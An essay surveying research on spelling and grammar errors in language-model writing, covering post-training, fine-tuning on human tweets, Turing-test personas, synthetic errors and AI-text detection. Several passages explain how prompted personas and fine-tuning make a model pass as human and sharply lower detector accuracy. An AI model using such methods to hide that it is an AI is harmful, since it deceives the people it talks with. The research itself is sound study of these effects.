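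Post-training can make an individual habit more or less common. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), a Llama 3.1 base model wrote four em dashes in ten essays, and its post-trained version wrote none. With counts this small, all four would fall in the base model's essays by chance about 5% of the time even if both versions used dashes at the same rate. Some other assistants have a reputation for overusing them.

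### Bringing suppressed errors back

If post-training only makes errors rare, a little further training should bring them back. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) trained four assistants on either 800 or 2,000 tweets by people. Before and after this training, they asked the assistants for casual tweets on subjects such as Brexit and abortion. A spelling checker scored the tweets for typos and nonstandard spellings. The 11,000 tweets by people had an average score of 0.017.

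| Assistant | Score before training on tweets | Score after training on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0084 | 0.019 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0063 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0094 | 0.015 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0085 | 0.014 |

Before the training, the assistants had roughly half the human score, even though they were asked to write casually. Afterwards, all four were close to it. At about 25 words each, 2,000 tweets contain some 50,000 words, far too few to teach a model English misspellings from scratch. Most of the increase probably came from spellings the models had already learned in pretraining.

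A spelling checker flags slang and unusual names as well as misspellings, so the score isn't purely a count of errors. A typical human tweet and a typical assistant tweet also scored almost the same, probably because most tweets contain nothing for the checker to flag.

The extra training also brought swearing and contractions closer to human rates. The assistants had almost stopped swearing, but afterwards they swore about as often as people, although OpenAI's content filters had approved the training tweets. Before the training, GPT-4o used about twice as many contractions as people did, and afterwards it used about the same number. Part of the earlier gap came from people's punctuation errors, because they often leave out the apostrophe, as in "I cant believe it", and the software did not count those contractions.

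### Asking an assistant to make mistakes

A prompt can also call for errors. The best-known cases come from the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and decides who is human. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have run several versions with language models. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they varied whether the prompt included instructions to make spelling, grammar and capitalization errors. The most successful prompt described the model as a poor speller because it typed so quickly, but included an instruction not to overdo the errors, especially at the start. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used the same instructions, and judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time.

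In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a model side by side. One prompt gave the model the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. It ruled out full stops at the end of sentences and apostrophes in contractions but, unlike an earlier prompt, didn't ask for misspellings. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time with this persona and 36% of the time without it.

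The persona changed the model's tone, length, slang and punctuation all at once, so the result doesn't show how much the punctuation mattered. Linguistic style was the most common kind of reason judges gave for their verdicts, at 27%, and one judge explained a choice with "they had a typo". Jones and Bergen argue that surface tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the model had to seem more human than a real person. But a missing apostrophe could make a model seem more human than a person who punctuates carefully, which weakens their argument. Testing the same persona with and without the punctuation rules would show how much those rules mattered.

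Matching a particular person's mixture of errors is much harder than leaving out every apostrophe, which follows the same rule each time. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate 15 people learning English. Each prompt described the learner's nationality, level and past essays, and listed their most common errors with counts, such as 37 misspellings and 17 wrong articles. The models then wrote essays on new topics, and a grammar checker compared the rate and types of errors with the learner's own.

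On this measure, where higher is better, GPT-5.4 scored 0.514 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.472. A Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters scored 0.513 from the same kind of prompt, so GPT-5.4's far greater ability gave it almost no advantage. Yang and colleagues trained the small model first on essays and corrections from 200 learners, then on each simulated learner's own work, which raised its score modestly to 0.562. The trained models used greedy decoding, which makes errors rare and may have lowered their scores.

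Programming shows a similar pattern. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched real students' faulty code less closely than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did. A stronger assistant is therefore not necessarily better at imitating beginners' mistakes.

Prompted assistants can also use different markers of informality than people do. In the study by Dawkins and colleagues, Llama models asked for casual tweets used more slang than people did. Llama 3 8B more often used "ppl" and "omg", while people more often wrote "lol" and "u".

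### Artificial errors for grammar correctors

Developers of grammar and spelling correctors need pairs of wrong and corrected sentences. Real pairs are scarce, so developers make more by adding errors to clean text. *A Methodology for Generative Spelling Correction via Natural Spelling Errors Emulation* (Martynov, Baushenko and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this without a language model. One compares real misspelled sentences with their corrections, records which errors occur and where, and uses those statistics to add errors to clean sentences. The other follows rules, such as replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Even the first method doesn't necessarily produce errors as often as people make them. For the main training text, the researchers multiplied the number of errors per sentence by ten so that the corrector would train on more of them.

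Language models can produce errors that are harder to write rules for. *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too* (2024) examined 100 Estonian sentences containing errors made by several models and found that 25% to 45% of the changes were problematic. Prompted GPT models made fewer problematic changes, but Llama models trained on real errors came closer to the mix of errors people make. The generated text had too few word-order and missing-punctuation errors, and correctors trained on it fixed far fewer errors of those kinds.

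When models imitate bad writing, they don't include errors such as missing commas or misplaced words, perhaps because these are less noticeable than misspellings. But misspellings are a small minority of the errors on real websites.

Researchers who need errors at exact frequencies still use rules to add them. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) added errors in articles, prepositions, verbs and spelling to prompts, in the proportions found in collections of learners' essays. This let the researchers control the type, number and position of the errors. For *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, researchers instead asked a model for ten versions of each prompt as a learner might phrase it, and discarded the implausible ones by hand.

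### Misspelled prompts and remaining slips

After a user writes "definately", a base model should assign a higher probability to further errors. This effect should be weaker in an assistant model, which can treat the user's writing and its own as coming from different writers, particularly if its training examples included clean replies to messy messages.

No published study seems to have measured how often assistants repeat a user's misspellings. The closest evidence is about word reuse in general. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that replies from both base and post-trained models stayed closer to the wording of the previous message than people's replies did. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the gap was 0.061 for the base model and 0.046 for the assistant. Assistants therefore still reuse a user's words, but they could easily correct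 the spelling when they do.

Post-trained models may well correct users' errors more often than they repeat them, since some tend to fix even typos they were asked to copy. Names and technical terms are the most likely exceptions. If a user misspells an unfamiliar surname, the assistant has no other spelling to use.

Post-training doesn't make a model better at handling misspelled input. Zhao and colleagues found that typos often lowered the accuracy of post-trained models as much as that of base models, or more. On a set of mathematics questions, the accuracy of Gemma assistants fell from about 48% to 33% with 40% typos added to the text. Example answers and rewards evidently teach a model to write cleanly but do little to help it read misspelled text.

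Assistants still misspell words occasionally, but the evidence is anecdotal, and nobody appears to have published an error rate for 2026 assistants. In one case, Claude wrote "contribuves" for "contributes". "V" isn't next to "t" on the keyboard, and the result doesn't sound like "contributes", so neither a typing slip nor spelling by ear would explain it. The error looks more like GPT-2's "oceansic" than like the misspelled Greek plurals, which could easily have come from a person.

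### Typos as a sign of human authorship

Because assistants spell so well, some people now add typos on purpose to show that they wrote a text themselves. In *Contrariwise*, a column in *The Saturday Evening Post*, Hollandbeck (2026) objects that a typo proves nothing, because anyone can tell an assistant to misspell one word in every 2,000, or delete an "r" from "embarrassment" by hand. Fraudsters have long put small mistakes in their emails to make them look authentic. Hollandbeck adds that models learned from imperfect writing and can make the same mistakes unprompted. They can, but they seem to do so rarely.

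A misspelling is weaker evidence of a human author when more people add errors to an assistant's text to pass it off as their own. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of short texts by people contain a misspelling, compared with 1% of texts by assistants. A misspelling then multiplies the odds of a human author by 40. If one in ten of those who pass off an assistant's text as their own makes sure that it contains a misspelling, the share of such texts with one rises to 10.9%, and a misspelling multiplies the odds by less than 4. A text without misspellings is weak evidence of an assistant in either case, since 60% of the texts by people have none either, and many people use a spelling checker.

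When assistants aren't trying to fake errors, errors are a very good sign that a person wrote the text. Wu and colleagues built a detector that corrects a text's grammar and measures how much the text changes. They tested it on assistants that had not been told to make mistakes. Given one text by a person and one by an assistant, the detector ranked them correctly about 98.6% of the time.

Training a model to imitate people's writing can make its text harder to detect. A detector that Dawkins and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's tweets distinguished them from human tweets with 99.9% accuracy. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 2,000 human tweets, a detector trained in the same way was only 71.6% accurate. Human judges did worse, with 61% accuracy before the fine-tuning and 54% after it, where guessing would give about 50%. Some of them said they expected proper grammar from an AI, which helped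 them with the ordinary GPT-4o but misled them about the fine-tuned version.
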